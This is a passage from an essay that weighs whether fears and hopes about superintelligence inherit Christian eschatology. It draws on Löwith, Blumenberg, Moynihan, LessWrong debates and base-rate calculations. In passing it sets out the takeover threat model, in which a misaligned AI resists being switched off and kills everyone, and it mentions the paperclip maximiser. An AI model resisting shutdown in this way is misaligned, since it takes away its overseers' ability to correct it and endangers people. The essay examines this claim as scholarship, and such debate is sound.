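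Her main examples are Altman, Andreessen and Dario Amodei, all of whom lead or fund AI companies. Someone applying her method to people who mainly issue warnings would start with the passages where they too speak of a coming age. AI-safety papers often say that a system must share "human values" or that "humanity" must keep control of its future. Christian writers once spoke for mankind similarly, and people who had not been consulted asked who was included. The title *Whose Safety?* asks this of the field, and a safety researcher could take the question seriously without giving up any forecast about what a superintelligence would do.

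## Asking what religious ancestry proves

Suppose Singler and Geraci are right, and people who write about superintelligence have absorbed much of their story from Christianity. Lonsdale's viewers might take that as a reason to disbelieve the story. Philosophers in post-war Germany spent decades arguing about the same inference as it applied to the idea of progress, and they made most of the arguments that people now make in disputes about AI.

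### Löwith's case against progress

In *Meaning in History* (1949), Karl Löwith argued that the modern belief in progress is Christian eschatology in disguise. His paper *The Theological Implications of the Philosophy of History*, which announced the book, gives a shorter version of the argument.

He wrote that the ancient Greeks never asked what history as a whole was for. They saw order in the recurring motions of the heavens, and they expected cities to grow and decay as living things do. When Carthage fell, the Roman general Scipio remarked that Rome would one day meet the same end, and the historian Polybius thought few remarks were wiser. The Hebrew prophets, by contrast, saw the past as a promise about the future, and Christians later gave all of history a single plot, from creation to judgement.

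Löwith used two books to mark the change to modern thinking. In 1681 the French bishop Bossuet described world history, from the creation to Charlemagne, as the work of providence. In 1756 Voltaire continued the history from Charlemagne, but put human reason in God's place. People who believed in progress still expected history as a whole to reach a future fulfilment, and Löwith thought this expectation came from Jewish and Christian belief. He concluded that modern people who hope for a better world "are still Jews and Christians", even if they don't think of themselves that way.

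Löwith was attacking a hope, so in the dispute over AI his argument applies more closely to Andreessen's vision of a splendid future and Kurzweil's rising curves than to the fear that everyone will die.

### Blumenberg's reply

Hans Blumenberg, a younger German philosopher, attacked the thesis at a 1962 congress that Löwith attended. He expanded the attack into a 1966 book, published in English as *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1983). He complained that it had become too easy to trace modern ideas and practices to religious origins. Scholars had described the modern work ethic as secularised monastic discipline, and the university examination as a secularised Last Judgment.

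The word "secularisation" had long referred to the state's seizure of church property, and Blumenberg thought it still implied theft. So he asked anyone making that accusation to identify the property and show that it belonged to the Church and that someone took it without the Church's consent.

He thought the case against progress failed this test. The Christian end of the world comes from outside history, whereas progress grows out of what people are already doing. Progress is also a hopeful idea, while the Church soon began praying for God to delay the end, and medieval Christians feared the Last Judgment more than they hoped for it. The first Christians expected the end within their own lifetimes. When it failed to come, theologians themselves moved the decisive events into the past and accepted that the world would last, so nobody outside the Church had to take the doctrine away.

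Blumenberg offered another origin for the idea. Astronomers had found that their measurements improved as the record of observations grew longer, and seventeenth-century critics had argued that modern writers could equal the ancients. He thought people generalised from successes like these, first to knowledge and then to society.

That leaves Hegel and Marx, who presented progress as the necessary course of all history, which does sound like a doctrine of salvation. Blumenberg's explanation was that Christianity had taught Europeans to expect an account of history as a whole. When they lost confidence in the Christian account, they still wanted one, so they stretched a modest idea about science until it seemed to provide it. He called this "reoccupation" because people had put a new idea in the place an old one had left empty. On his view, modern ideas were not wrongly taken from Christianity,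 though people may expect too much of them.

AI forecasts are an awkward case for Blumenberg's distinction between progress and eschatology. Forecasters expect the singularity to come out of work that engineers are already doing, as progress does, but also to break history in two, as the Last Judgment does. Blumenberg also distinguished speeding up what people do from shortening the time the world has left. Luther wanted the shorter time, and in 1532 he objected when his colleague Melanchthon allowed the world another four hundred years. Some AI forecasters expect both the acceleration and the early end.

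Many scholars think Blumenberg won his debate with Löwith, but Griffioen (2020) argues in *Contested Modernity* that he refuted a position Löwith did not hold. In Griffioen's reading, Löwith criticized the belief in progress because it fell short of two ideals, pure faith and pure reason, not because it came from Christianity. A Christian knows that the hope of salvation rests on faith, and Polybius drew his conclusions from events that anyone could study. The modern believer in progress wants the Christian's assurance and the historian's authority without justifying either.

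The philosopher Robert Pippin, whom Griffioen quotes, reads Löwith less generously. He thinks Löwith often assumed that pointing out a modern belief's Christian background was enough to expose it. But if Griffioen is right, neither man thought that ancestry alone could refute a belief. The complaint Griffioen finds in Löwith is about what supports the belief now, so it would hold even if the belief had no ancestors.

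### Perfect minds and unlimited power

Thomas Moynihan's *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* applies this dispute to AI. Moynihan is a visiting researcher at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, so he works close to the people he is writing about, and he says he does not want to undermine the cause of AI safety.

He begins with Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit who served as a stretcher-bearer in the First World War. In the last winter of the war, Teilhard watched the moon rise over no-man's-land and saw the Earth's future in its dead surface. He came to believe that intelligence would escape that fate, because technology was joining humanity into a kind of planetary brain whose mind would leave human flesh behind. Teilhard looked forward to this, though he wrote a few years later that it demanded the "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind" and compared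 the new being's arrival to a tumour that pushes humanity aside.

Moynihan thinks the idea that a perfected mind must dispose of human beings grew out of an old association between perfection and ending. In Greek, *teleios* (perfect) shares a root with *telos* (end), and a related word means to die. Neoplatonist philosophers taught that a soul reaches perfection by losing whatever makes it a separate thing. Christian theologians then applied this idea to history, which they thought would also reach perfection by ending. Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop, warned against reaching perfection too quickly. The medieval Brethren of the Free Spirit, whom Moynihan calls "the spiritual accelerationists of their day", were more impatient. They reasoned that God stands above moral rules, so people who wanted to become godlike should throw off the rules too.

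Moynihan gives safety advocates different forerunners. Islamic theologians of the Ashʿarite school, and later Christian ones such as William of Ockham, objected to philosophers who thought God had to create a rational and orderly world. They distinguished God's "ordered" power, which keeps to natural law and does no wrong, from God's "absolute" power, which covers everything God could possibly do. This left people facing an agent that could change any matter or mind and that nobody could predict or restrain. Moynihan sees the same distinction between aligned and unaligned superintelligence. He also compares the theologians' frightening thought experiments with the "paperclip maximiser", a hypothetical AI that turns the world into paperclips because its makers gave it that goal.

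Some of these parallels are better evidence of descent than others. Teilhard can be linked to transhumanism through the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word and wrote the introduction to the English edition of Teilhard's best-known book. Moynihan names no comparable link between Ockham and anyone who works on alignment. People who think hard about a very powerful agent with unknown intentions are likely to separate what it could do from what it will do, whether or not they inherited the distinction from Ockham. The resemblance might therefore show only that the theologians and the engineers were reasoning about similar problems.

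### Apocalypse and extinction

In a 2020 history of the idea of human extinction, Moynihan argued that the idea is modern and differs sharply from religious apocalypse. An apocalypse makes sense of history by completing the moral order of the universe. The dead rise, God judges them, and the persecuted learn that their suffering had a purpose. Extinction, which Moynihan calls "only the ending of sense", ends the moral order with nothing fulfilled. The animals who cared about right and wrong disappear, and the physical universe continues without them, with no tendency of its own to bring about what they valued.

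Yudkowsky forecasts extinction in this sense. If a misaligned AI kills everyone, it kills both the careful and the reckless, and nobody survives to say that the careful were right. His forecast therefore offers very little to someone who wants the comforts of an apocalypse.

The machine complicates the distinction because an intelligence might still be active in the universe after such a catastrophe. Someone who shares Teilhard's outlook could see the machine as the fulfilment of history and the loss of humanity as a necessary part of it. The same event would then be an apocalypse to that person and an extinction to Yudkowsky. They would disagree about whether the machine's goals had any worth, and knowing that both stories have religious forerunners doesn't settle that disagreement.

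The distinction also does not show that fears of extinction are free of religion. Moynihan now thinks that such fears tempt people to expect more from an idea than it can provide. His example is Bertrand Russell, a firm atheist who wrote with great self-pity about the eventual death of the universe, as if someone had promised him that what is valuable would last for ever. Moynihan suspects that he made the same mistake at the end of his 2020 book, where he considered whether intellect might finally triumph over nature.

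### The argument from ancestry in steps

Moynihan uses "genealogical undermining" for attempts to discredit an idea by showing that it had a non-rational origin. Applied to a belief about AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. People hold the belief because they inherited a religious expectation.
2. That expectation does not track the truth, meaning that it would have led them to the belief whether or not the belief was true.
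3. They have no independent grounds for the belief.
4. Therefore they are not justified in holding it.

The conclusion is only about whether the belief is justified. Declaring the belief false because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. If you read the time from a clock and then learn that the clock stopped yesterday, you lose your reason to think it is ten past four. It may still be ten past four, and if your phone shows the same time, you can go on believing it.

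The argument depends on premise 3, which rules out the phone. Proving the first two premises would show only that people came to a belief in a bad way, and they might since have found good grounds for it. A critic who can also prove premise 3 hardly needs the other two, because nobody should be confident of a claim that has no grounds, wherever it came from.

Griffioen gives the example of Thierry Baudet, the leader of a Dutch populist party, who called concern about the climate a "masochist heresy" and a secularised belief in the Flood. Stories of the Flood may affect how some campaigners talk about rising seas, but tide gauges and satellites measure the sea level independently of those stories. Baudet's remark therefore fails at premise 3 even if what he implied about the campaigners' psychology is correct.

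The first two premises support a weaker conclusion, that a forecaster's confidence is poorer evidence for listeners who cannot check the reasoning. They also give us reason to examine what counts as an independent ground, since an argument may seem strong only to people who already expect the world to end. One remedy is to show the argument to capable people who were never taught to expect the world's end.

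### Chemistry and alchemy

Chemistry is a useful check on this reasoning because it descends from alchemy and we know how it turned out. In 1669 Hennig Brand, an alchemist in Hamburg, boiled down large quantities of urine, hoping to make gold. He obtained phosphorus, a waxy substance that glowed in the dark. Brand had no good reason for the experiment, but anyone could see the result. Other alchemists believed that the philosopher's stone would let people live for ever, and nobody has found grounds for that belief.

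By the nineteenth century, chemists had abandoned the belief that one metal can turn into another, and they were right to, given what they knew. In 1901, Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy found that the element thorium was changing into other elements by itself. Soddy later recalled that Rutherford told him not to call it transmutation, or people would take them for alchemists. Rutherford feared that people would commit the genetic fallacy by rejecting the finding because of its link to alchemy, even though he had evidence for it.

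All three beliefs came from alchemists, so nobody could have used their ancestry to decide which to keep. AI forecasts are harder to test than chemical claims, because nobody can run a trial of human extinction the way Brand could repeat his experiment. The independent grounds for an AI forecast have to be arguments and experiments on weaker systems. These take more judgement to interpret than Brand's result did, so inherited expectations have more room to influence the conclusion.

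### The claim that AI could kill everyone

Christian tradition is an uncertain source for this belief, because it taught people to expect judgement and rescue. A critic could reply that people kept the expectation of an imminent end and dropped the rescue. Even if the critic is right, and such an expectation does not track facts about computers, the argument still needs premise 3, and this belief has independent grounds to examine. Nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, and a misaligned one would have a reason to resist anyone who tried to switch it off.

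These are claims about machines and engineering, and a person who had never heard of the Book of Revelation could assess them. Some people who have assessed them find them weak and may be right. To show that, they have to identify the step that fails, and once they have, their case doesn't depend on the history of religion.

The word "could" makes this a fairly modest claim. The claims that AI will almost certainly kill everyone, or that it will do so within a few years, are much stronger, and the reasons just given don't support them without further argument. When a forecaster's confidence or urgency goes beyond the reasons given, an expectation of the end of the world inherited from religion becomes a more plausible explanation for the excess.

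### The claim that aligned AI would complete history

Moynihan finds a second belief among some people concerned with AI risk. They seem to expect an aligned superintelligence to find the best answer to every problem, or at least to end disagreement. They also seem to think humanity should then make the result permanent and spread it through the universe. He compares this to the Christian millennium, a happy, unchanging age on Earth after ordinary history ends.

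Anyone defending this belief without theology would need to show that there is one best way to arrange human life, that a machine could recognise it, and that people would never later have good reason to change it. Greater intelligence might help a machine recognise the best arrangement, but it isn't evidence that one exists. Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas whom Moynihan quotes, thought that "some among the Great Goods cannot live together", so every choice between them may involve a permanent loss. Moynihan adds that people improve their values by revising them, and a final settlement would stop that. He would prefer to make the world "survivable rather than solved".

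Religious ancestry also explains more in this case. If Löwith is right about the Greeks, people had to learn to ask how history as a whole will turn out. Those who inherit the question tend to assume it has an answer, and they then answer it with whatever modern idea is available, as Blumenberg's account of reoccupation describes. Premises 1 and 2 are therefore plausible, and premise 3 is close to true, so the argument is much stronger here than it is against the claim about extinction.

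Blumenberg also had a practical reason to distrust such beliefs. If history had a final goal, he wrote, people who thought they knew it could feel entitled to use everyone else as a means of reaching it. He preferred the idea of endless progress, which disappoints each generation but gives none of them an excuse to use others this way.

Many safety advocates do not expect history to end in perfection. Toby Ord, for example, wants humanity to reflect for a long time before committing to a particular future. The more ordinary hope that AI will cure diseases is also much less open to this criticism, because researchers can test whether a drug works.

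The hope of filling the universe with conscious life falls somewhere in between. Moynihan points out that theists once believed God had already filled the cosmos with life, and that people turned the belief into a project after science failed to find anyone out there. But a longtermist can defend the project by arguing that more good lives make a better world. Critics can dispute that argument, but they would have to answer it on its merits.

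A person can stop believing in a perfect future and still accept the warning about AI. The stakes are then lower, because the loss of a flawless civilisation across the galaxies no longer counts, but several billion people would still die if the warning were right.

### What would change the verdict

The independent grounds for the extinction claim could fail. Engineers might develop a dependable way to check the goals of systems more capable than themselves, or AI might permanently stop improving well short of human ability. If believers then kept issuing the same warning with the same confidence, premise 3 would be true of them, and an inherited expectation of the end of the world would explain well why they had not changed their minds. Weaker evidence of religious influence would be a survey in which people from cultures with no tradition of a final judgement read the same arguments as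 everyone else and found them wholly unconvincing.

The claim that aligned AI would complete history lacks evidence that rival moral traditions would come to agree. Suppose developers in several countries separately built AI systems, started each from a different tradition, and found that the systems all arrived at the same detailed settlement. Suppose also that people who had begun as opponents examined the settlement freely, accepted it, and still accepted it a generation later, when they had the power to undo it. That would be an independent reason to think that some questions about how to live have a final answer. The belief's descent from Christian ideas about the millennium would then matter as little as Brand's hope of making gold from urine matters to the existence of phosphorus.

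## Weighing AI forecasts against failed prophecies

A belief's origin proves little about whether it is true, but the record of similar beliefs may be better evidence. The Baptist preacher William Miller told his followers that Christ would return by 21 March 1844, then by 18 April. One of his followers then settled on 22 October. Harold Camping, a Christian radio host, announced the Rapture for 21 May 2011. People have been predicting a new world, or the end of this one, for at least two thousand years. Someone who knows only this record has good reason to expect the next prediction to fail too.

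Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026) makes a stronger case by focusing on educated people who thought technology was about to destroy civilisation and leaving out most religious prophets. He says this fear became popular only after the First World War. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly from the air. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard popularised the idea of a "cobalt bomb" with fallout that would stay lethal for years, and for a decade or two the public feared that one war could irradiate the whole Earth. Nobody built such a bomb, and the weather would have spread its fallout too unevenly to cover the planet. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) forecast mass starvation in the 1970s. Later fears included exhausted metal supplies, nuclear winter and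 a planet too hot to live on.

Landau-Taylor thinks people make the same mistake each time. Somebody shows that a catastrophe is possible in principle, and others then treat it as imminent, often using elaborate models built on guesses. The public waits twenty or thirty years for an apocalypse and then loses interest, without anyone having to admit an error.

Some of the failed prophecies Landau-Taylor lists are less clearly failures than they look. He says smog and acid rain receded after engineers developed better filters and landfills and wealthy countries made industry use them. When people act on a warning and the danger passes, the warning looks like a false alarm. Baldwin was wrong that the next war would destroy civilisation, but right that it would bring the mass bombing of cities, and Landau-Taylor estimates that the war killed about 7% of Europe's population. A government that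 took Baldwin's warning seriously would have prepared better than one that dismissed it as another Millerite prophecy.

Landau-Taylor agrees that technology's power to destroy grows over time, and he doesn't conclude that AI is harmless. He wants people to judge each prediction on its technical merits and reject any argument with missing steps.

### The LessWrong exchange

In January 2010 a LessWrong user called taw used the outside view, one of the rationalists' favourite techniques, to argue against some of their beliefs. The outside view estimates how likely something is from the success rate of similar past cases, called a reference class, rather than from the details of the case (the inside view). *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable* put the Singularity in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil" and gave that class a success rate of 0%. It gave the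 same rate to beliefs in nearly omnipotent beings and to promises of eternal life, which included cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Taw invited readers to accept the low odds, find a better class, or explain which situations the outside view gets wrong.

Experiments support the technique. Psychologists asked one group of people to plan their Christmas shopping in detail, and on average they expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. A group that gave no plans expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students who expected to complete essays ten days early completed them one day early, and when asked, they said this was usual for them. They would have predicted more accurately by relying on their past record instead of their plans.

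Yudkowsky replied in the comments that taw's rule amounted to "On average, nothing ever happens for the first time", and asked what it would have implied about the Wright brothers. He then put taw's scepticism in the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, gave that class a success rate of zero, and invited taw to respond, calling the exchange "Reference Class Tennis".

Yudkowsky gave the serious version the following month in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. He argued that the outside view works for homework because the same student with the same habits writes each essay, so a new essay differs from the earlier ones no more than they differ from each other. Nobody has a comparable set of past cases for the distant future. A forecaster can choose among a hundred reference classes, and Yudkowsky suspected that most people choose the one that supports what they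 already believe. He also thought people were using the phrase "outside view" to stop discussion, as if anyone who went on to ask how a self-improving AI might work were only showing off.

One of Yudkowsky's targets was Robin Hanson, an economist who had made his own forecast from the history of economic growth. Hanson objected that he had spent more time than most on the arguments about the Singularity and had never tried to end the conversation. He thought the outside and inside views differed only in degree. An outside view relies on surface features that people have found useful in many cases, while an inside view relies on longer chains of inference from concepts with less of a track record, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving". Pointing out that a kind of argument tends to be weak does not forbid people from making it. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson usually didn't halt conversations,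 though he thought one of Hanson's posts had done so and that taw had done it more blatantly.

Hanson was right about that, but Yudkowsky's point about the barrel still holds. Roko, the user who posted the basilisk later that year, gave the best explanation of why. Grouping cases by their visible features works when it also groups them by the hidden features that determine the outcome. A student's past deadlines are a good guide because they reflect the student's diligence. Miller's Second Coming and a self-improving computer program would work in entirely different ways, and the hidden feature they might share is the psychology of the people who expect them. Taw's class therefore shows how often people announce a new world when none is coming, which is very useful to someone who has heard only the announcement but much less so to someone who can examine the program.

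The thread also includes long-range cases where the outside view worked well. A commenter called Larks recalled that people worried in the 1890s that coal would run out and in the 1960s that food would, and that anyone who had looked at earlier decades would have correctly expected growth to continue. Yudkowsky accepted the examples but wondered whether Larks had chosen them because they came out right. Nobody could tell, because nobody had a list of past forecasts, and Taw's 0% figure came from memory. Another commenter asked for a dataset of big past forecasts about science and technology, with their outcomes.

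### Visitors in robes

Six years later, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk in Zagreb and published it as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People". Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended it again this June.

Cegłowski asks his audience to imagine people in funny robes at the door, who say that a UFO will visit Earth in two years and that humanity must prepare. Even if you can't fault their case after an hour of questions, he thinks you should decline, because they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and everything you know about the world suggests a cult. He knows he is easily persuaded himself. He used to drive home through the Vermont woods listening to a radio show about the paranormal, and would pull over under a streetlight, sure that a UFO was about to take him. He calls the proper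 response "epistemic learned helplessness", a term from Scott Alexander, who as a young man believed every crackpot history he read, and then every rebuttal. Since the histories contradicted each other, Alexander decided that his finding an argument convincing was poor evidence that it was true.

Cegłowski then says a cautious person would notice that the machine in AI risk arguments is all-knowing, all-powerful, and either kind or diabolical, and that the people calling for urgent action need money. He counts four ways a friendly superintelligence could make people immortal, and asks what other belief system offers so many.

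Matthew Gray replied to Cegłowski for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. His *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) covers 22 of Cegłowski's arguments, half of them about how AI would work. For instance, Cegłowski observes that Stephen Hawking could not talk his cat into a carrier, and Gray answers that an AI with an internet connection could hire someone to put the cat in.

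Gray agrees with the outside view that an idea's cranky appearance should count against it. But he thinks appearance mainly helps predict how good the arguments will be, so it should count for little once you have heard them. Religion and medicine both promise to heal the sick, and people tell them apart by looking at the reasoning and the results. He also distrusts objections that work equally well against true and false claims. Suppose Norman Borlaug, the agronomist whom many people credit with saving a billion lives, had predicted that he would do so. A critic could have dismissed him simply because hardly anyone in history could truthfully have said the same.

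Most people who expect to save a billion lives are wrong, so a critic who dismissed them would usually have been right. Gray's better point is that a rule that misses every "first" is tolerable when people can catch its mistakes with easy experiments, but nobody can run one on human extinction. He admits that the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI is "a huge problem". He also lists five propositions, including that a mind can grow more powerful without growing kinder, and says he would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski if he stopped believing any one of them. The list gives doubters specific claims to dispute, which the visitors in robes did not offer.

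In *The AI messiah*, posted on effective altruists' own forum, Briggs (2022) saw in their worries about AI a familiar claim that a god-like creature is coming, perhaps soon, and that humanity will either prepare properly and enjoy heaven on earth or fail to prepare and perish. He explained in the comments that he wasn't trying to talk anyone out of working on AI, but found it remarkable that people could know about all the gods who had failed to arrive and still believe that this one would.

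One commenter replied that a physicist describing atomic weapons in 1942 would have sounded just as wild, as would a scout telling the Aztec court in 1519 that strangers had landed in giant boats. The court had heard many false forecasts from its priests, but it would have been a mistake to treat the scout as another priest. The same commenter doubted that there have been many independent messianic stories, since Christianity is the largest and has influenced so many of the others. Another commenter argued in the community's defense that it reasons more carefully than most millenarians do, but that is a claim about its conduct and needs its own evidence.

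### Two calculations

These disagreements are easier to judge with numbers. All the inputs below are illustrative, because nobody has done the count needed to get real ones.

Taw's method leads to Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of an event from its past record. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the estimated chance of success on the next trial is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The added 1 and 2 keep a short run of failures from reducing the estimate to zero. With 0 successes in 200 prophecies, the estimated chance that the next one comes true is 1/202, or about 0.5%.

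Using the rule would be justified if the new forecast were another ball from the same barrel and we knew nothing else that set it apart. The rule also treats every success rate as equally likely at first, so it would have given the first prophet in history a generous 50% chance. And the trials have to be independent. If the 200 prophecies are variations on ten original stories, as the commenter's point about Christianity suggests they might be, the record is closer to 0 in 10 and the estimate rises to 1/12, or about 8%.

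The other method starts with the technical arguments and treats the resemblance to prophecy as evidence. For example, a reader might judge from the arguments alone that the warning has a 10% chance of being true. If 60% of true warnings and 90% of false ones look millenarian, then among 1,000 equally well-argued warnings, 60 of the 100 true ones and 810 of the 900 false ones would look millenarian. The AI warning is one of those 870, so its chance of being true falls to 60 out of 870, or about 6.9%.

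To justify this method, someone would have to estimate the 10% without letting the resemblance influence them. The other two figures should come from past warnings, ideally scored by people who don't know how each one turned out. Those two figures probably won't differ enormously, because a true warning of human extinction would also describe the end of the world and sound urgent.

The resemblance would have to be far stronger evidence to bring a 10% estimate down to Laplace's 0.5%. If 90% of false warnings look millenarian, only about 4% of true ones could look that way. Someone who starts at 0.5% can reach 10% only if the technical arguments are about 22 times as likely to turn up when the danger is real as when it isn't. Gray thinks good arguments can be evidence that strong. Cegłowski, remembering the Vermont woods, doubts that an argument's power to persuade him is anywhere near that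 strong as evidence.

### Counting the resemblance once

In the second calculation, the resemblance multiplies the odds that the warning is true by two-thirds. A critic might add that the movement has a prophet, has converts, and asks for money. If each of these features multiplied the odds by another two-thirds, the estimate would fall from 6.9% to about 2.1%. Ten features counted this way would lower it from 10% to 0.2%.

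But the features tend to occur together. Anyone who believes the world may end soon is likely to sound urgent, look for recruits and raise money, whether or not the belief is correct. The 60% and 90% already apply to warnings that look millenarian as a whole, so learning that this one also raises money adds almost nothing. The remarks by Andreessen, Lonsdale and Cegłowski add little either, since all three noticed the same resemblance.

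The two calculations can't be combined either. Applying the two-thirds to Laplace's 0.5% gives 0.33%, but this counts the same evidence twice, because the 200 prophecies were included for looking millenarian. A forecaster's own failed predictions, including Yudkowsky's, are separate evidence and can fairly lower the estimate further.

### Predictions nobody could record

A commenter on taw's post pointed out a problem with the zero success rate: if a prediction of human extinction comes true, nobody is left to record it. Suppose prophets on a thousand inhabited planets each predict extinction, and half of them are right. Historians on the 500 surviving planets will find that every such prediction on their planet failed. They would find the same thing if no prophet anywhere had been right, so the record can't show which case we are in.

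No one would survive to record a fulfilled extinction prophecy, but this helps AI forecasters only a little because most failed prophecies were not about extinction. People would have survived to record the return of Christ that the Millerites predicted for 1844, or the famines that Ehrlich predicted. If 20 of the 200 prophecies were about literal extinction, excluding them leaves 0 successes in 180, and the chance that the next prophecy comes true under Laplace's rule rises from 0.5% to 0.55%.

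The selection effect matters much more for someone who compares AI only with past predictions of total extinction, because survivors can't learn from that record how often such predictions are right. The effect removes one reason to doubt the AI forecast but gives no reason to believe it.

### Other classes to choose from

Hanson based his forecast on past economic transformations. By his figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the human population doubled every 230,000 years under hunting and every 860 under farming, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Each change made growth roughly 60 to 270 times faster. Another such jump would reduce the doubling time to weeks, and Hanson estimated one or two. Yudkowsky thought the cases too different from one another to support this forecast. He said that if he had to make such a comparison, he would compare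 self-improving AI with the origin of life and the arrival of human design, and would expect cautious forecasters to look "pathetically overconservative".

Warnings from a technology's own builders have a mixed record. Alexander Fleming warned in 1945 that careless use of penicillin would breed resistant bacteria, and it did. Szilard helped start the American bomb project, but the cobalt bomb he warned about never appeared. Cegłowski opens his talk with a third case, in which physicists at Los Alamos calculated before the first atomic test whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and found a satisfactory margin of safety. This is the most useful precedent for AI because the builders investigated their own fear and showed that it was unfounded. They could do this because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. AI researchers have no comparable theory of what a superintelligence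 would do, so nobody can yet settle the fear about AI in the same way.

Environmental and health warnings appear to have a far better record than prophecies. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), a chapter in a European Environment Agency report, covers 88 supposed cases of needless regulation. Irish Environment lists the four that the agency accepted as false alarms: an American swine flu scare, saccharin, food irradiation and a southern corn blight. In about thirty of the others, the evidence showed a real risk.

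But not all of the other 84 were vindicated. A critic writing for Cambridge Network complained that an alarm could count as false only if regulators had already acted on it and the authors had high confidence that the risk was low, so an unfounded scare that regulators ignored would not qualify. The European Environment Agency also states that nobody took preventive action in most of the cases in its two reports on early warnings, so those cases are not a fair sample of warnings in general. A warning about saccharin is also very different from a warning about extinction.

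AI forecasts deserve almost no belief, considerable belief, or an investigation, depending on the reference class. Roko's test is the best way to choose a class. It favours classes whose members would cause harm in similar ways, but none of these classes passes it well. They are still useful against extreme confidence, since someone who is 99% sure of doom or of safety has to explain why so many reasonable comparisons support other conclusions.

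### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Cegłowski also complains that "enormous numbers multiplied by tiny probabilities are the hallmark of AI alarmism". This kind of reasoning goes back to the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal, who argued that believers gain an infinite reward if God exists and lose little if God does not. Any chance of an infinite reward, however small, outweighs a finite loss, so a prudent person should try to believe. The usual objection is that other gods are possible too, including one who punishes people for believing out of prudence. Believing then carries a tiny chance of infinite punishment as well as a tiny chance of infinite reward, and the calculation no longer gives a reason to believe.

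Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky named, replaces the infinite reward of Pascal's wager with a finite one. An unarmed stranger asks for the $100 in your wallet and promises to repay you by magic tomorrow. You put the chance of repayment at one in a quadrillion. The stranger then promises a billion billion dollars, which makes the expected payment $1,000, so by simple arithmetic you should hand over the money. If you become more doubtful, the stranger can always name a larger sum. Most people take this as proof that something is wrong with the arithmetic, though philosophers disagree about what.

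Some arguments for working on AI risk have this form. Cegłowski quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagining so many happy future lives that, at one teardrop of joy each, they could refill the oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia. With stakes that large, a one-in-a-trillion chance of helping can seem more important than fighting malaria. Cegłowski grew up hearing a similar argument from communists, who said people had to go without basic comforts until the Party had finished fixing the world. The objection about rival gods applies here too, because when the chance of helping is that small, the chance of doing harm may be just as large. Landau-Taylor points out that Yudkowsky's warnings inspired some founders of the AI companies.

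The comparison fails when the stated probability is high, as it usually is among people who work on AI safety. Hubinger's estimate in September was more than 10% within a decade, and Toby Ord's in 2020 was 10% over the next century. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate for extinction or something similarly bad was 5%. Sceptics give figures that are lower but still not tiny. In a 2022 tournament, the median estimate of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 3% among specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.

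These figures are all alarming even without counting trillions of future people. With eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths. The superforecasters' 0.38% amounts to about 30 million. Laplace's rule, applied as if AI forecasters were just more failed prophets, gives 0.5%, or about 40 million. Governments spend heavily on much smaller dangers. An individual donor may have only a tiny chance of making the difference, but so does a voter, and few people consider voting a case of Pascal's mugging.

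The figures may be wrong. Landau-Taylor thinks we can't learn when superintelligence will arrive by collecting guesses, however many experts contribute, and he could fairly say the same about guesses of extinction. Cegłowski's visitors would also state a high probability, probably close to 100%. Forecasters who state a high probability can rebut the charge of Pascal's mugging, but they still have to give reasons for their number.

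## Checking whether the community corrects its mistakes

Most people who hear a forecaster's reasons can't check them, so they have to judge whether the forecaster would notice a mistake. Anyone who calls AI safety a cult is in effect saying that its forecasters wouldn't. Gyges (2026) makes the charge bluntly in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, claiming that the field centres on a sex cult started by a fan-fiction author and that everyone else who works on AI safety is "a smokescreen" for it.

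The sex has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. A cult's forecasts deserve little trust because its members would keep their beliefs whatever the evidence. Gyges's own argument has a little of the same fault, because Gyges counts a researcher with no ties to Berkeley as part of the smokescreen rather than as evidence against the theory.

Four tests help to tell whether a group is closed:

1. Do its members say in advance what would change their minds?
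2. How have their past predictions turned out?
3. What happens to people who disagree?
4. Are the people who vouch for the forecasts independent of one another, and of anyone who profits?

### Dorothy Martin's flood

Many people think psychologists have proved that believers whose prophecy fails only believe harder. The evidence came from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They had infiltrated a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages. Martin expected a great flood on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers to rescue her followers the day before. Neither came. According to the book, Martin then received a message saying God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light, and followers who had shunned publicity began looking for converts. The next year,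 Festinger used the case to present his theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done.

For *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) went through Festinger's newly unsealed papers and found that the group had been recruiting for months before the predicted flood. Martin's chief followers, Charles and Lillian Laughead, sent her messages to magazines and planned a book of her teachings, and three days before the flood was due Riecken noted "a great deal of proselytizing". The psychologists also classified similar events differently depending on the date. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining her ideology to a cemetery salesman, which they treated as part of a quiet period. But they treated her hour-and-a-half lecture to an Air Force sergeant on 18 December, after the saucers had missed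 an appointment, as a burst of recruiting.

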